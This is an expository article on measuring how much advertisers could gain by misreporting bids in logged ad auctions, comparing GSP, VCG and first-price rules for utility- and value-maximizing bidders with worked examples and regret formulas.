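# Measuring how much a bidder could gain by misreporting, from logged auction data

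## Auctions, truthful bids and the gain from misreporting

An auction is truthful if no bidder can gain by misreporting its willingness to pay. Many auctions in daily use are not truthful. Economists use the term regret for the most a bidder could have gained from a false bid in a past auction. The companies that run auctions keep records of the bids, so they can measure regret afterward by changing one recorded bid, working out what the auction would then have done, and comparing the bidder's two outcomes.

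Most of this work concerns online advertising, where a computer may run a new auction each time somebody opens a page. In *Neural Auction*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021) describe a trial that covered about a billion auctions in two weeks, using 1% of the traffic of Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform.

### Slots, clicks and three ways to set a price

A page has room for only a few ads, and the positions, called slots, are worth more near the top because people click more on ads there. The click rate of a slot, β, is the probability that a user clicks on an ad in it. In a sealed-bid auction, each advertiser submits one bid, the most it says it will pay for a click, without seeing the other bids. The platform computes a ranking score for every ad and assigns the slots from best to worst in order of score, highest first. It charges an advertiser only when a user clicks on its ad.

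So a single bid has to cover several different slots, which is unusual for an auction. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006), in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, justify this by assuming that a click is worth the same to the advertiser in every slot, so a better slot is worth more only because it brings more clicks. In the simplest version, the ranking score is the bid itself. Yahoo ranked ads that way in 2006, while Google multiplied each bid by a quality score that partly reflected how often users clicked on the ad.

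Three bidders now compete for two slots on a page, with click rates 0.10 and 0.07. A would pay up to 10 per click, B up to 8 and C up to 4. Ads rank by bid alone. If all three report honestly, A gets the first slot, B gets the second and C gets nothing. The prices A and B pay depend on the pricing rule.

In a first-price auction a winner pays its own bid, so A pays 10 per click and B pays 8. Overture, which later became part of Yahoo, began selling search ads this way in 1997, and prices kept changing. Edelman and colleagues describe three advertisers with values of $10, $4 and $2 per click competing for two slots. The second advertiser bids $2.01 to be sure of a slot, the first then needs to bid only $2.02 for the top slot, the second responds with $2.03, and so on. Whoever could revise a bid fastest had the advantage, which encouraged spending on bidding robots.

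The generalized second-price auction (GSP) charges each winner the lowest bid that would have kept its slot. When ads are ranked by bid alone, this is the next bid down (ignoring the extra cent that search engines typically added), so A pays 8 and B pays 4. When ads are ranked by bid times quality score, an ad with a quality score of 2 pays 4 if the ad just below it has a ranking score of 8. Google introduced GSP in February 2002, and Overture followed.

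The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, or VCG, charges a winner for the harm its presence does to the other bidders. Without B, C would have had the second slot and its 0.07 clicks per page view, worth 0.07 × 4 = 0.28 to C. B therefore pays 0.28 per page view for those 0.07 clicks, or 0.28 / 0.07 = 4 per click, the same as under GSP.

A's absence would have helped both of the others. B would have moved up to the first slot and gained 0.03 clicks per page view at 8 each, which is 0.24. C would have moved into the second slot, again a gain of 0.28. The harm comes to 0.52 per page view, and A's slot yields 0.10 clicks, so A pays

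(0.03 × 8 + 0.07 × 4) / 0.10 = 5.2 per click.

| Pricing rule | A pays per click | B pays per click | Expected revenue per 100 page views |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 10 | 8 | 156 |
| GSP | 8 | 4 | 108 |
| VCG | 5.2 | 4 | 80 |

The last column assumes the same honest bids under all three rules, but bidders bid differently under different rules, so the column doesn't rank the rules by profit. Edelman and colleagues prove that GSP has an equilibrium (a set of bids that no advertiser wants to change on its own) in which everybody pays the VCG price. In this auction, B would then bid 5.2 instead of 8, which would lower A's price to 5.2.

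Platforms have chosen between the rules partly on practical grounds. Varian and Harris (2014), in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, recount that Google seriously considered moving from GSP to VCG in the summer of 2002. It shelved the idea because its engineers were busy with the fast-growing GSP system, VCG was harder to explain, and advertisers would have had to raise the bids they were used to. Ten years later, Google adopted something close to VCG for ads it matches to a page's text. Facebook was using VCG by 2014.

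### What counts as truthful

Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, give the standard definition of a truthful auction, known as dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, which requires that honest reporting be best for every bidder, whatever its valuation and whatever the others report. The last condition is the most demanding. It means that learning about rivals' bids would never give a bidder a reason to change its own.

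A truthful bid is the bidder's willingness to pay, which Liu and colleagues write as m. This can differ from what a click is worth to the bidder, for instance if its budget is tight. Some bidders want the largest surplus of value over payment, which is the textbook case, while others want the most value within a price limit. GSP is truthful for bidders who maximize value in this way, but not for those who maximize surplus.

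A first-price auction is not truthful for that bidder. A winner who bid its true value pays that full value and gains nothing, so any lower bid that still wins the same slot is better.

An advertiser can gain by misreporting in GSP, even though a winner's own bid does not enter into its price. The bid still decides which slot the advertiser gets, and a lower slot can be enough cheaper to be worth taking. Edelman and colleagues show this with two slots, which receive 200 and 199 clicks an hour, and three advertisers whose honest bids are $10, $4 and $2. The top advertiser pays $4 a click. If it bids $3 instead, it moves to the second slot, where it gets one fewer click an hour and pays $2 a click.

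VCG removes the incentive to misreport by charging each bidder for the harm it causes the other bidders. Taking a top slot that gets only one more click than the next causes very little extra harm, so VCG would charge $2.01 a click for it here, against $2 for the slot below. Under this rule, a bidder does best by bidding truthfully, whatever its rivals do.

*A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) gives two examples of untruthful auctions used in practice, first-price auctions for display advertising and GSP for search advertising.

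### Regret with hindsight and without

Ex-post regret is the most a bidder could have gained in a finished auction by misreporting instead of bidding honestly, with every other bid unchanged. It cannot be negative, because the bidder could always have kept its honest bid. Dütting and colleagues use regret to measure truthfulness, since an auction is truthful exactly when every bidder has zero regret across all the valuations that can occur. Work on ad auctions has kept this definition, including *A Joint Auction Framework with Externalities and Adaptation* (2025).

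"Ex post" means after the event. Ex-post regret is calculated with hindsight, so the bidder can fit its misreport exactly to rival bids that were secret at the time. A real bidder usually has to choose before it knows those bids. Expected regret is the most it could gain on average over many auctions by using the same misreport, or the same rule for shading bids, in all of them. Expected regret can never exceed the average of the ex-post regrets, since a misreport chosen separately for each auction does at least as well as one chosen for all of them. Dütting and colleagues use a similar name, "expected ex post regret", for the average with hindsight.

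"Regret" also has a technical meaning in online learning, the study of algorithms that make a long series of decisions and improve as the results come in. There it means the total amount an algorithm has lost relative to a benchmark, typically the best fixed choice. It measures how well the algorithm learned, whereas ex-post regret measures how much a bidder could have gained by misreporting under an auction's rules.

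Both senses of "regret" can appear in the same work. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (2019) uses a learning algorithm to estimate the gain from misreporting, and evaluates the algorithm by its "pseudo-regret". Deng (2020) uses "regret" in one chapter of *Dynamic Mechanism Design in Complex Environments* for revenue that a seller's policy fails to collect, and in the next for what a buyer loses by bidding truthfully.

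Ex-post regret does not require anyone to feel regret. A bidding program can have a large ex-post regret even if it never finds out what its rivals bid.

### Why a verdict of yes or no is too coarse

Under the strict definition, an auction is untruthful if even one bidder can gain from one misreport against one set of rival bids. This test is binary, so it can give very different auctions the same label. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* compares a first-price auction with a second-price auction that has a dynamic reserve price, meaning that the seller sets the minimum price from the bids themselves. Neither is truthful, but the first-price auction is in some sense worse.

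The gain from misreporting can vary with the circumstances even under a single auction rule. In Edelman and colleagues' example, the two slots receive 200 and 199 clicks an hour. If they received 200 and 100 instead, no advertiser could gain under GSP by misreporting when its rivals bid truthfully. The top advertiser would then have no incentive to misreport, although GSP is still not truthful in general.

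Many auctions built with machine learning are only approximately truthful, which is another reason to measure the gain from misreporting. A yes-or-no test of truthfulness would not distinguish the design in *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) from a first-price auction, yet the paper reports a relative regret below 4% at each of the nine true values tested. This result covers a narrow situation, since the test held the rival's bid at 0.3 throughout.

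### Who measures, and what they can see

Theorists try to prove that an auction is truthful. *Challenges in Online Ad Marketplaces* (Schrijvers, 2021), a survey of research done at Meta, explains that a platform would also want to measure truthfulness because the code behind its auctions has grown too large for anyone to check by hand. A proof that the auction rule is truthful gives little assurance about the code if it has bugs.

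Auctions can also be chained together. *Envy, Regret, and Social Welfare Loss* (Colini-Baldeschi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2019) describes intermediaries that first hold an auction among their own clients and then enter the winner in a publisher's auction. The combination may not be truthful even when each auction is truthful on its own. The platform has commercial reasons to want to know whether bidders can gain by misreporting. Bidding is simple when honest bids are optimal, which may keep advertisers from leaving, and misreports can harm the quality of the service by giving slots to the wrong ads.

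A platform holds its own code and everybody's bids, so it can rerun a recorded auction with one bid changed to see how the outcome changes, as many times as its computing capacity allows. That is why Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues can define regret for each auction using the actual rival bids. However, the platform doesn't know the bidders' real willingness to pay, since it sees only what they chose to report.

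An advertiser has roughly the opposite problem. It knows what it would pay, but it sees only its own bids, its own wins and the prices it paid. Even the reserve price may be hidden from it. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018) develops tests for a buyer that observes only the cost of the impression (one showing of its ad). Such a buyer cannot run the same auction twice, so it has to spend real money trying different bids in different live auctions. By comparing the average results, it learns about expected regret.

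Demand-side platforms, which buy advertising space on behalf of many advertisers, often can't see inside the publisher's auction, just as advertisers can't. An advertiser wants to know the regret at its own known value, but *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* assumes that a demand-side platform wants to know the worst-case regret over every value a client might have.

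## Deciding whether bidders maximise utility or value

Before computing regret, an analyst has to decide what counts as a gain for the bidder. Under GSP, bidder A in the earlier example could bid below 8 and drop to the second slot, where it would get fewer clicks at half the price. This is a gain if A wants the largest surplus, but a loss if A wants as many clicks as it can get for 10 or less each.

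### The two objectives

Let v be the worth of a click to the bidder, p the price per click, and x the click rate of the slot it wins. A utility maximizer wants the largest expected surplus per page view,

u = (v − p) · x.

Such a bidder gives up clicks whenever the saving is big enough.

A value maximizer refuses any price above its willingness to pay, m. Among the outcomes it can accept, it prefers the one with the most value, v · x, which here means the highest slot. It considers price only when outcomes have equal value, and then prefers the lower price. Wilkens, Cavallo and Niazadeh (2017) set out this definition in *GSP*, and Liu and colleagues adopted it for the ads on Taobao.

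### What makes an auction truthful for each

With the rivals' bids fixed, let x(b) be the click rate of the slot that a bid of b wins. Whether bidders maximise utility or value, a truthful auction needs a monotone allocation, meaning that x(b) never falls as b rises. The payment needed for truthfulness depends on which of the two they maximise.

For utility maximizers, if losers pay nothing, the payment per page view has to be

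P(b) = b · x(b) − ∫₀ᵇ x(z) dz,

a formula that goes back to the economist Roger Myerson in 1981. The bidder pays its bid for every click, less a discount that depends on what lower bids would have won. Suppose a click is worth v and the bidder bids b. Its surplus, v · x(b) − P(b), works out as (v − b) · x(b) + ∫₀ᵇ x(z) dz. An honest bid would have brought ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz. Subtract one from the other, and the cost of the misreport is the integral of x(z) − x(b) from z = b to z = v. If b is below v, every z in that range wins at least as good a slot as b does, so the cost cannot be negative. If b is above v, both the difference and the direction of the integral change sign, and the result is the same.

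For value maximizers, the winner must pay the critical price, the lowest bid that would have kept its slot. A bidder who honestly bids its maximum price m pays no more than m, because the critical price of a slot cannot exceed a bid that won it. A lower bid wins either the same slot at the same price or a worse slot, which a value maximizer never prefers. A higher bid may win a better slot, but a bid of m failed to win that slot, so the slot's critical price is above m, which is more than the bidder can accept.

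Each slot must be priced at its critical price. If the price were lower, a bidder with m between the two prices would overbid to get the slot. If it were higher, a bidder with m between the two would win the slot by reporting truthfully but pay more than its limit.

Ties are a small exception. A bidder whose m equals a critical price may lose the tie, and could then win the slot at an acceptable price by bidding slightly more. Wilkens and colleagues ignore this case because it has probability zero when bidders' values vary continuously.

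### One ranking, two sets of prices

With a single slot, the two payment rules agree because the click rate x(b) jumps once, at the critical price, and Myerson's formula gives that price.

With several slots, the rules give different prices. A wins nothing with a bid below 4, the second slot with a bid between 4 and 8, and the first slot with a bid above 8. Myerson's formula charges for each increase in A's click rate at the bid where the increase occurs, so the first slot costs 4 × 0.07 + 8 × 0.03 = 0.52 per page view, or 5.2 per click, which is the VCG price. The critical price is 8 per click, or 0.80 per page view.

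The gap of 0.28 equals 0.07 × (8 − 4). In general, let the slots from the lowest up to the one won have click rates β₁, β₂, …, βₖ and critical prices t₁, t₂, …, tₖ. The critical-price rule then charges more than Myerson's by

β₁(t₂ − t₁) + β₂(t₃ − t₂) + … + βₖ₋₁(tₖ − tₖ₋₁).

This discount keeps a utility maximizer from dropping to a cheaper slot. A value maximizer would not drop anyway, and the discount gives it a reason to overbid. If a value maximizer with m = 6 takes A's place, an honest bid wins it the second slot. Under VCG, it can bid 9 instead, win the first slot and pay 5.2, which is within its limit. So as long as the lower slots attract clicks and cost less, no set of prices makes this ranking truthful for both kinds of bidder.

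### Why Taobao's advertisers count as value maximizers

Liu and colleagues describe two representative types of advertiser on Taobao. One uses Optimized Cost Per Click and caps its bids. The other uses Multi-variable Constrained Bidding and sets a budget and a limit on its average cost per click or per acquisition (a sale, for instance). Both want as many clicks or sales as possible within those limits, and an automated bidding service calculates the most each advertiser will pay for each page view. This argument rests on the design of the products, so it is good evidence of what the software does but weaker evidence of what the advertiser ultimately wants.

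The choice of objective greatly affected what the researchers could claim. Earlier the same year, *Optimizing Multiple Performance Metrics with Deep GSP Auctions for E-commerce Advertising* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented a closely related auction from the same group at Alibaba, but treated advertisers as utility maximizers. That paper could claim truthfulness only for a page with one slot. For several slots, it claimed a symmetric Nash equilibrium instead, in which every advertiser prefers its own slot and price to any other slot at that slot's price. Both designs rank ads by a learned score and aim to charge the lowest bid that keeps the slot, so much of the difference between the two claims comes from what they assume bidders maximize.

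The value-maximizer model draws on Wilkens and colleagues' argument that advertisers rarely maximize profit. Brand advertisers, who want long-term awareness, have a mandate to reach people and treat cost as a constraint. Performance advertisers, who want immediate sales, judge a campaign by its return on investment (ROI), which is profit divided by price. A typical advertiser at Yahoo would try a product with a small budget, measure the ROI, and spend more if the ROI was satisfactory. Advertisers who do this pass up profitable ads whose ROI is positive but too low to satisfy them.

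If an advertiser requires an ROI of at least γ, then (v − p)/p ≥ γ, so it will pay at most

m = v / (1 + γ).

It can simply bid m, and the auctioneer never needs to learn v or γ.

Wilkens and colleagues also argue that when γ is high, it hardly matters which objective the advertiser has. An advertiser who pays at most v/(1 + γ) keeps at least γ/(1 + γ) of a slot's value as profit. If the next slot down gets no more than that fraction of the current slot's clicks, the advertiser would not prefer it even if it were free. With γ = 1 the fraction is one half. In the A, B, C auction the second slot gets 70% as many clicks as the first, so the argument would apply to A only if γ were at least about 2.3.

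Lower slots also cost money, so a smaller γ is often enough. Under GSP, A pays 0.80 per page view for the first slot and would pay 0.28 for the second. The extra 0.03 clicks from the first slot cost 0.52, or about 17.3 each. A utility maximizer stays in the first slot if it values a click at more than that. Since A will pay at most 10 per click, this requires a γ above about 0.73.

Wilkens and colleagues checked bids from more than 100,000 auctions on Yahoo's homepage, all from a brief period within one day. If every advertiser required an ROI of 1, then in 80% of the auctions no advertiser could have gained by misreporting under GSP. As the required ROI approached 2, this was true of virtually all the auctions. But they assumed these ROI requirements rather than measuring them, so the result shows when the choice of objective is harmless, but not which objective advertisers had. The result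 also depends on how steeply clicks fall from slot to slot, which differs between pages.

The definition of ROI varies, too. In *Utility Maximizer or Value Maximizer*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2022) define it as value divided by price, rather than profit divided by price. They write that advertisers behave much like value maximizers once the required ROI is above 2 or 3, which corresponds to a γ above 1 or 2.

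### Limits that apply on average

The value-maximizer model caps the price in each auction, but many advertisers set limits for a whole day or campaign. Suppose an advertiser will pay 5 per click on average, and can buy one click at 2 and another at 7. With a cap of 5 in each auction, it buys only the first click. With an average limit, it buys both for an average of 4.5, but has to bid at least 7 to win the second. Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, also point out that a value maximizer with an average limit can bid above its value in some auctions and still meet its target. They cite evidence from AdX, Google's ad exchange, that advertisers there have ROI limits.

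The approximation gets worse when a page has several slots, because money saved in one auction can buy clicks in another. The first slot gets A 0.03 more clicks than the second and costs 0.52 more. If A could buy clicks elsewhere at 8 each, that 0.52 would buy 0.065 clicks, so A would get more clicks overall by dropping to the second slot. An advertiser that cares only about clicks would then underbid in GSP, as a utility maximizer does.

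Suppose a campaign wants the most total value within a budget, over many small auctions with rivals' bids fixed. Let λ be the extra value that one more unit of money would bring. The campaign then does best by maximizing v · x − λ · p · x in each auction, or equivalently (v/λ − p) · x. This is a utility maximizer's objective with v/λ in place of v. A limit on average cost leads to the same form with a different scaling factor.

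*Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) recounts an earlier result that fits the algebra: bidding the same multiple of value in every auction is optimal if and only if the auctions are truthful for utility maximizers. GSP with several slots is not truthful for them. Zero regret on value is therefore reassuring for advertisers with a real cap in each auction, but much less so for advertisers with a budget or an average target.

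Average limits also change which prices can be truthful. Deng and Zhang (2021), in *Prior-independent Dynamic Auctions for a Value-maximizing Buyer*, apply the limit to a period such as a day because, they argue, single transactions are normally too small to have their own targets. Their single buyer has values between 0 and 1 and must get, on average, value of at least τ times its payments. In one of their mechanisms, a buyer who bids b receives a fraction b of the item and pays b/τ per unit. Honest bidding is optimal even though the price rises with the buyer's own bid and so is not a critical price. Any misreport lowers the sum of the buyer's expected value and the slack in its ROI limit by the average of (v − b)². Honest bidding leaves no slack, and a misreport may not make the slack negative, so the buyer's expected value must fall by at least that much.

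### Misreporting to an automated bidder

Many advertisers now give a budget or a target to an automated bidder, often run by the platform, instead of choosing a bid for each auction. These advertisers can still lie, but now about their budget or target.

Alimohammadi and colleagues show how such a lie can pay. Two advertisers compete for four search queries, each sold separately in a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the next bid down. The queries are worth:

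| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

The true budgets are 20 and 49. Each automated bidder multiplies all of its advertiser's values by one factor and bids the results. If both advertisers report honestly, factors of 0.7 and 0.91 form an equilibrium. Advertiser 1 wins queries 1 and 2, worth 42.1 to it, and pays 19.11.

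If Advertiser 1 now reports a budget of 10, its factor rises to 1 and its rival's falls to about 0.22. Advertiser 1 wins queries 1, 2 and 3, worth 72.1, and pays 10. The rival cannot take back query 3 because Advertiser 1's higher bids bring the combined price of queries 3 and 4 to 50, one more than the rival's budget.

In this example, factors of 1 and 0.3 are also an equilibrium under the true budgets, and Advertiser 1 then wins the same three queries as when it lies. The lie is therefore better only than the worse of two possible honest outcomes. Alimohammadi and colleagues use a strict standard, under which the worst outcome of an honest report must be at least as good as the best outcome of any lie. First-price and second-price auctions both fail it, whether advertisers have budgets or cost targets. So does any auction that is truthful for utility maximizers, treats bidders symmetrically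 and gives the same allocation when all bids are scaled up by the same factor.

Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, instead compare the worst outcome of a truthful report with the worst outcome of a misreport, or the best with the best. They prove that, by either standard, no advertiser with a cost target gains by reporting a stricter one in a second-price auction. If each automated bidder must scale all its bids by a single factor, their proof covers only two advertisers. They do not prove the same for budgets.

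Expectations about which equilibrium will emerge therefore matter. Li and Tang follow the adjustment step by step instead of comparing equilibria, and give an example in which an advertiser wins more value by reporting a stricter ROI target in a second-price auction. The advertiser gains nothing at first, but the rivals' automated bidders then adjust one after another until the market settles where the advertiser is better off. Replaying a log with the rivals' bids unchanged would not show this gain.

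First-price auctions do better if automated bidders must use the same factor for every query. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that honest reports are then optimal, though they warn that advertisers may gain in other ways, such as by splitting a campaign in two. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) reports that the incentive to misreport values and budgets was very small in an earlier test of such a system on real-world data. Honest reports are no longer guaranteed to be optimal if bidders may instead optimize each bid separately. Alimohammadi and colleagues also find that the incentive to lie is weak when competition is intense on every query.

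### Mixed populations

A platform may well have both kinds of bidder. Lv and colleagues show that if the platform knows each bidder's type, it can rank everybody by bid and charge VCG prices to utility maximizers and GSP prices to value maximizers. But VCG prices are usually lower, so a value maximizer would gain by posing as a utility maximizer.

To prevent this, Lv and colleagues propose prices that depend on the slot and not on the kind of bidder who wins it. In their example, the resulting ranking places a value maximizer with a value of 8 above a utility maximizer with a value of 9, who prefers a lower slot at its lower price. The mechanism guarantees at least half of the highest possible total value, weighted by clicks. They prove that no truthful mechanism can guarantee more than 80%.

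Some bidders fall between utility maximizers and value maximizers. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Sponsored Search Auction Design Beyond Single Utility Maximization*, give each bidder a payment allowance. Only payment above the allowance reduces the bidder's utility, and the bidder never pays more than the slot is worth to it. A bidder with an allowance of zero is a utility maximizer, and one with an infinite allowance is a value maximizer.

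*Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a bidder who wants the largest surplus but has an ROI limit in every auction. With one item and no randomness, truthful outcomes depend essentially only on the most the bidder can pay, as they do for a value maximiser. When the auction can give the bidder different probabilities of getting the item, the bidder's value also matters. Click rates affect expected surplus in the same way as those probabilities, so an analyst cannot generally treat this bidder as a value maximiser on a page with several slots.

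### Choosing an objective for a set of logs

Bids alone cannot show whether bidders maximise utility or value. Wilkens and colleagues note that an earlier study had explained search bids as the equilibrium play of utility maximisers, with only small errors. The value-maximiser model would have had no error, because it assumes every bid in a GSP auction is truthful. But it would fit any other set of bids equally well, so the perfect fit is not evidence that bidders maximise value.

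Campaign settings are more useful. A fixed maximum bid per click with no other limit suits the value-maximizer model. A budget that regularly runs out, or a target for average cost, suggests the rescaled utility objective. With records of sales and profit margins, the analyst can also roughly estimate the γ an advertiser requires, then check whether the difference in clicks between slots is large enough that the choice between models doesn't matter.

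Changes in a bidder's bids over time are another clue. Under GSP, a value maximizer with a cap in each auction should bid the same whatever its rivals do. If a bidder's bids change with its rivals' bids while its own settings and the quality of the traffic stay the same, it is probably not this type of bidder. It could be a utility maximizer or automated software keeping to an average target.

Regret is usually worth reporting under both objectives. Rerunning an auction with a changed bid gives the new slot and price needed for both calculations, though regret on utility also requires an estimate of v. The two measures also detect different problems. Any auction with a monotone ranking and exact critical prices has zero regret for value maximisers, so a positive figure points to a failure of one of those conditions. Learned auctions may not meet them. Zhang and colleagues, for example, encourage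 a monotone ranking with a penalty during training, which does not guarantee one, and approximate their prices. Regret on utility can be large even when both conditions hold.

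## Computing regret on utility, on value and on payment

Regret on utility, on value and on payment differ in what counts as an improvement and in which misreports are allowed.

### Regret on utility

Suppose bidder i bids b and wins slot k at a price of pᵢ(b) per click. If a click is worth vᵢ to it, its surplus per page view is

uᵢ(b) = (vᵢ − pᵢ(b)) · β(k),

where β(k) is the slot's click rate. A loser gets no clicks and pays nothing, so its surplus is zero. The ex-post regret on utility is

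rᵢ = max over b′ of [uᵢ(b′) − uᵢ(vᵢ)].

The maximum is over every bid b′ the bidder could have made. The honest bid is vᵢ because a utility maximizer with no other limits is willing to pay up to what a click is worth to it.

This regret is an amount of money, so it can be compared with the cost of cheating. In *Payment Rules through Discriminant-Based Classifiers*, Dütting, Fischer and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a bidder will presumably bid honestly if working out a good misreport costs more than the bidder expects to gain from it. They know of no further direct implication for how bidders behave in equilibrium, unless the regret is zero everywhere.

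*Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* uses expected regret instead, which puts the maximum outside the average:

R(v) = max over b′ of E[u(b′) − u(v)].

E is the average over the rivals' bids. The order matters. For example, suppose A values a click at 10 and faces two GSP auctions equally often, with the usual click rates of 0.10 and 0.07. Rivals B and C bid 8 and 4 in one auction, and 9 and 8 in the other.

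With hindsight, A would drop to the second slot in both auctions, gaining 0.22 in the first auction and 0.04 in the second, or 0.13 on average. But in the first auction this requires a bid between 4 and 8, which would win nothing in the second auction, where A would lose the 0.10 surplus it gets by bidding honestly. The best single misreport for both auctions therefore gains (0.22 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.06 on average.

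### Regret on value and regret on payment

A value maximizer wants the best slot it can get within its limit and, after that, the lowest price. Liu and colleagues wrote one formula for each of these wishes. Let kᵢ be the slot that bidder i wins with its honest bid bᵢ, and kᵢ′ the slot that it wins with a misreport b′. Then

Ψ_v = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/β(kᵢ)) · max over b′ of [(β(kᵢ′) − β(kᵢ)) · 1{pᵢ(b′) < mᵢ}]

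and

Ψ_p = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/(β(kᵢ) · pᵢ(bᵢ))) · max over b′ of [(β(kᵢ) · pᵢ(bᵢ) − β(kᵢ′) · pᵢ(b′)) · 1{kᵢ′ = kᵢ}].

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 when it doesn't. Both formulas take the maximum over misreports separately for each bidder in each auction, so they measure ex-post regret.

In Ψ_v, the difference β(kᵢ′) − β(kᵢ) is the number of extra clicks per page view from the misreport. Dividing by β(kᵢ) expresses it as a fraction of the clicks the bidder already had. The worth of a click would multiply both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and the analyst doesn't have to estimate it. The analyst does need mᵢ, the bidder's willingness to pay, because the condition pᵢ(b′) < mᵢ rules out slots too expensive for the bidder. A misreport that breaks the condition scores zero, the same as no change.

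In Ψ_p, β(kᵢ) · pᵢ(bᵢ) is what the honest bidder pays per page view. The condition kᵢ′ = kᵢ admits only misreports that win the same slot, so the click rate cancels and each bidder's term becomes

1 − (lowest price for the same slot) / (honest price).

If the price doesn't depend on the bidder's own bid within a slot, this is zero.

The factor 1/N averages over all N advertisers in the auction, including those who won nothing. For a set of logs, the analyst then averages over the auctions.

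### The three measures on one auction

In the auction between A, B and C, the bidders are willing to pay 10, 8 and 4 per click. To compute regret on utility, we assume that a click is also worth these amounts to them.

Under GSP, A wins the first slot at 8 and gets a surplus of (10 − 8) × 0.10 = 0.20. Any bid between 4 and 8 would put it in the second slot at a price of 4, for a surplus of (10 − 4) × 0.07 = 0.42. So A's regret on utility is 0.22. Neither B nor C can gain by misreporting, because the first slot would cost B 10 per click and the second would cost C 8, twice its limit.

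Both percentages are zero under GSP. A already has the best slot, B and C can't afford to move up, and no bidder can lower the price of its current slot.

Under VCG, A pays 5.2 for the first slot and has a surplus of 0.48. Dropping to the second slot would again give it 0.42, so it stays. The interesting bidder is now B, which wins the second slot at 4. If it bids just over 10, it takes the first slot and pushes A down to the second. The calculation of its price is the same as for A earlier, but with A's bid of 10 in place of B's 8:

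(4 × 0.07 + 10 × 0.03) / 0.10 = 5.8 per click.

The first slot's price of 5.8 is below B's limit of 8, and the slot gets 0.10 / 0.07 = 1.429 times as many clicks. B's regret on value is therefore 42.9%. If B were a utility maximizer, it would lose by this move, because its surplus would fall from (8 − 4) × 0.07 = 0.28 to (8 − 5.8) × 0.10 = 0.22.

In a first-price auction, honest bidders pay their full value and have no surplus. A can keep the first slot by bidding just over 8, which cuts its payment by nearly 20% and raises its surplus to nearly 0.20. B can keep the second slot by bidding just over 4, which cuts its payment by nearly 50% and raises its surplus to nearly 0.28. A gains more by taking the second slot instead, where a bid of just over 4 raises its surplus to nearly 0.42.

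| Pricing rule | Bidder | Honest outcome | Regret on utility | Regret on value | Regret on payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSP | A | Slot 1 at 8 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| GSP | B | Slot 2 at 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VCG | A | Slot 1 at 5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VCG | B | Slot 2 at 4 | 0 | 42.9% | 0 |
| First-price | A | Slot 1 at 10 | approaches 0.42 | 0 | approaches 20% |
| First-price | B | Slot 2 at 8 | approaches 0.28 | 0 | approaches 50% |

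C wins nothing and cannot gain under any of the three rules. If C is counted as a zero, the average Ψ_v over all three bidders is 14.3% for VCG, and the average Ψ_p approaches 23.3% for the first-price auction.

Only the first column of regrets depends on what a click is worth. Suppose A still refuses to pay more than 10, but a click is worth 20 to it. Under GSP, its surplus from reporting honestly is then (20 − 8) × 0.10 = 1.20, compared with (20 − 4) × 0.07 = 1.12 in the second slot. Its regret on utility falls to zero, but the two percentages don't change.

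Regret on payment is a bad sign whatever the bidder's objective. Paying less for the same slot always increases surplus, by the honest payment per page view times the percentage cut. For A in the first-price auction, this increase is 1.00 × 20% = 0.20, which is below its regret on utility of 0.42, as expected. Regret on value does not imply a gain in surplus, as B's loss of surplus under VCG shows.

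### Why GSP and VCG swap verdicts

When considering a better slot, a utility maximizer looks at what the extra clicks cost, while a value maximizer checks whether the average price per click for the whole slot is within its limit. Each auction ties a different one of these two prices to the rivals' bids.

GSP sets the average price per click. B can't afford the first slot because it would have to pay A's bid of 10 for every click there. But the extra clicks A gets in the first slot cost about 17.3 each, and A values them at only 10, so it gains by bidding less and giving them up.

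Under VCG, a bidder pays the displaced rival's bid for each extra click in the first slot. A pays 8, which is B's bid, and B would pay 10, which is A's bid. A utility maximizer therefore buys the extra clicks only if it values a click at more than the rival's bid. But B's average price in the first slot would be only 5.8, because it includes the cheaper clicks B would have had in the second slot anyway. At that average price, a value maximizer can afford the first slot and gains by bidding more.

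The gap between the two prices also determines whether a bidder gains by bidding lower or higher. An analyst who tries only lower bids will find all of A's regret under GSP but none of B's under VCG, because B has to raise its bid by more than a quarter to gain.

Papers define Ψ differently, so anyone comparing published figures should check the formula. *Contextual Generative Auction with Permutation-level Externalities for Online Advertising* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as regret on utility divided by honest utility, summed over the winners of each auction and averaged over auctions. By that definition, GSP would score 0.22 / 0.20 = 110% in the A, B, C auction. In the paper's own test, which used auctions from Taobao's logs with new bids generated from assumed distributions of value, GSP scored 14.7% under one distribution and 18.3% under the other, and VCG scored zero under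 both. Liu and colleagues give GSP a Ψ of zero, which is also correct because it applies to a different type of bidder.

### Why a first-price auction has no regret on value

A bidder whose truthful bid failed to win a better slot in a first-price auction can win that slot only by bidding more than its willingness to pay. It would then pay its bid, which is over its limit. So regret on value is zero in any first-price auction with a monotone allocation, however much a misreport could cut the bidder's payment.

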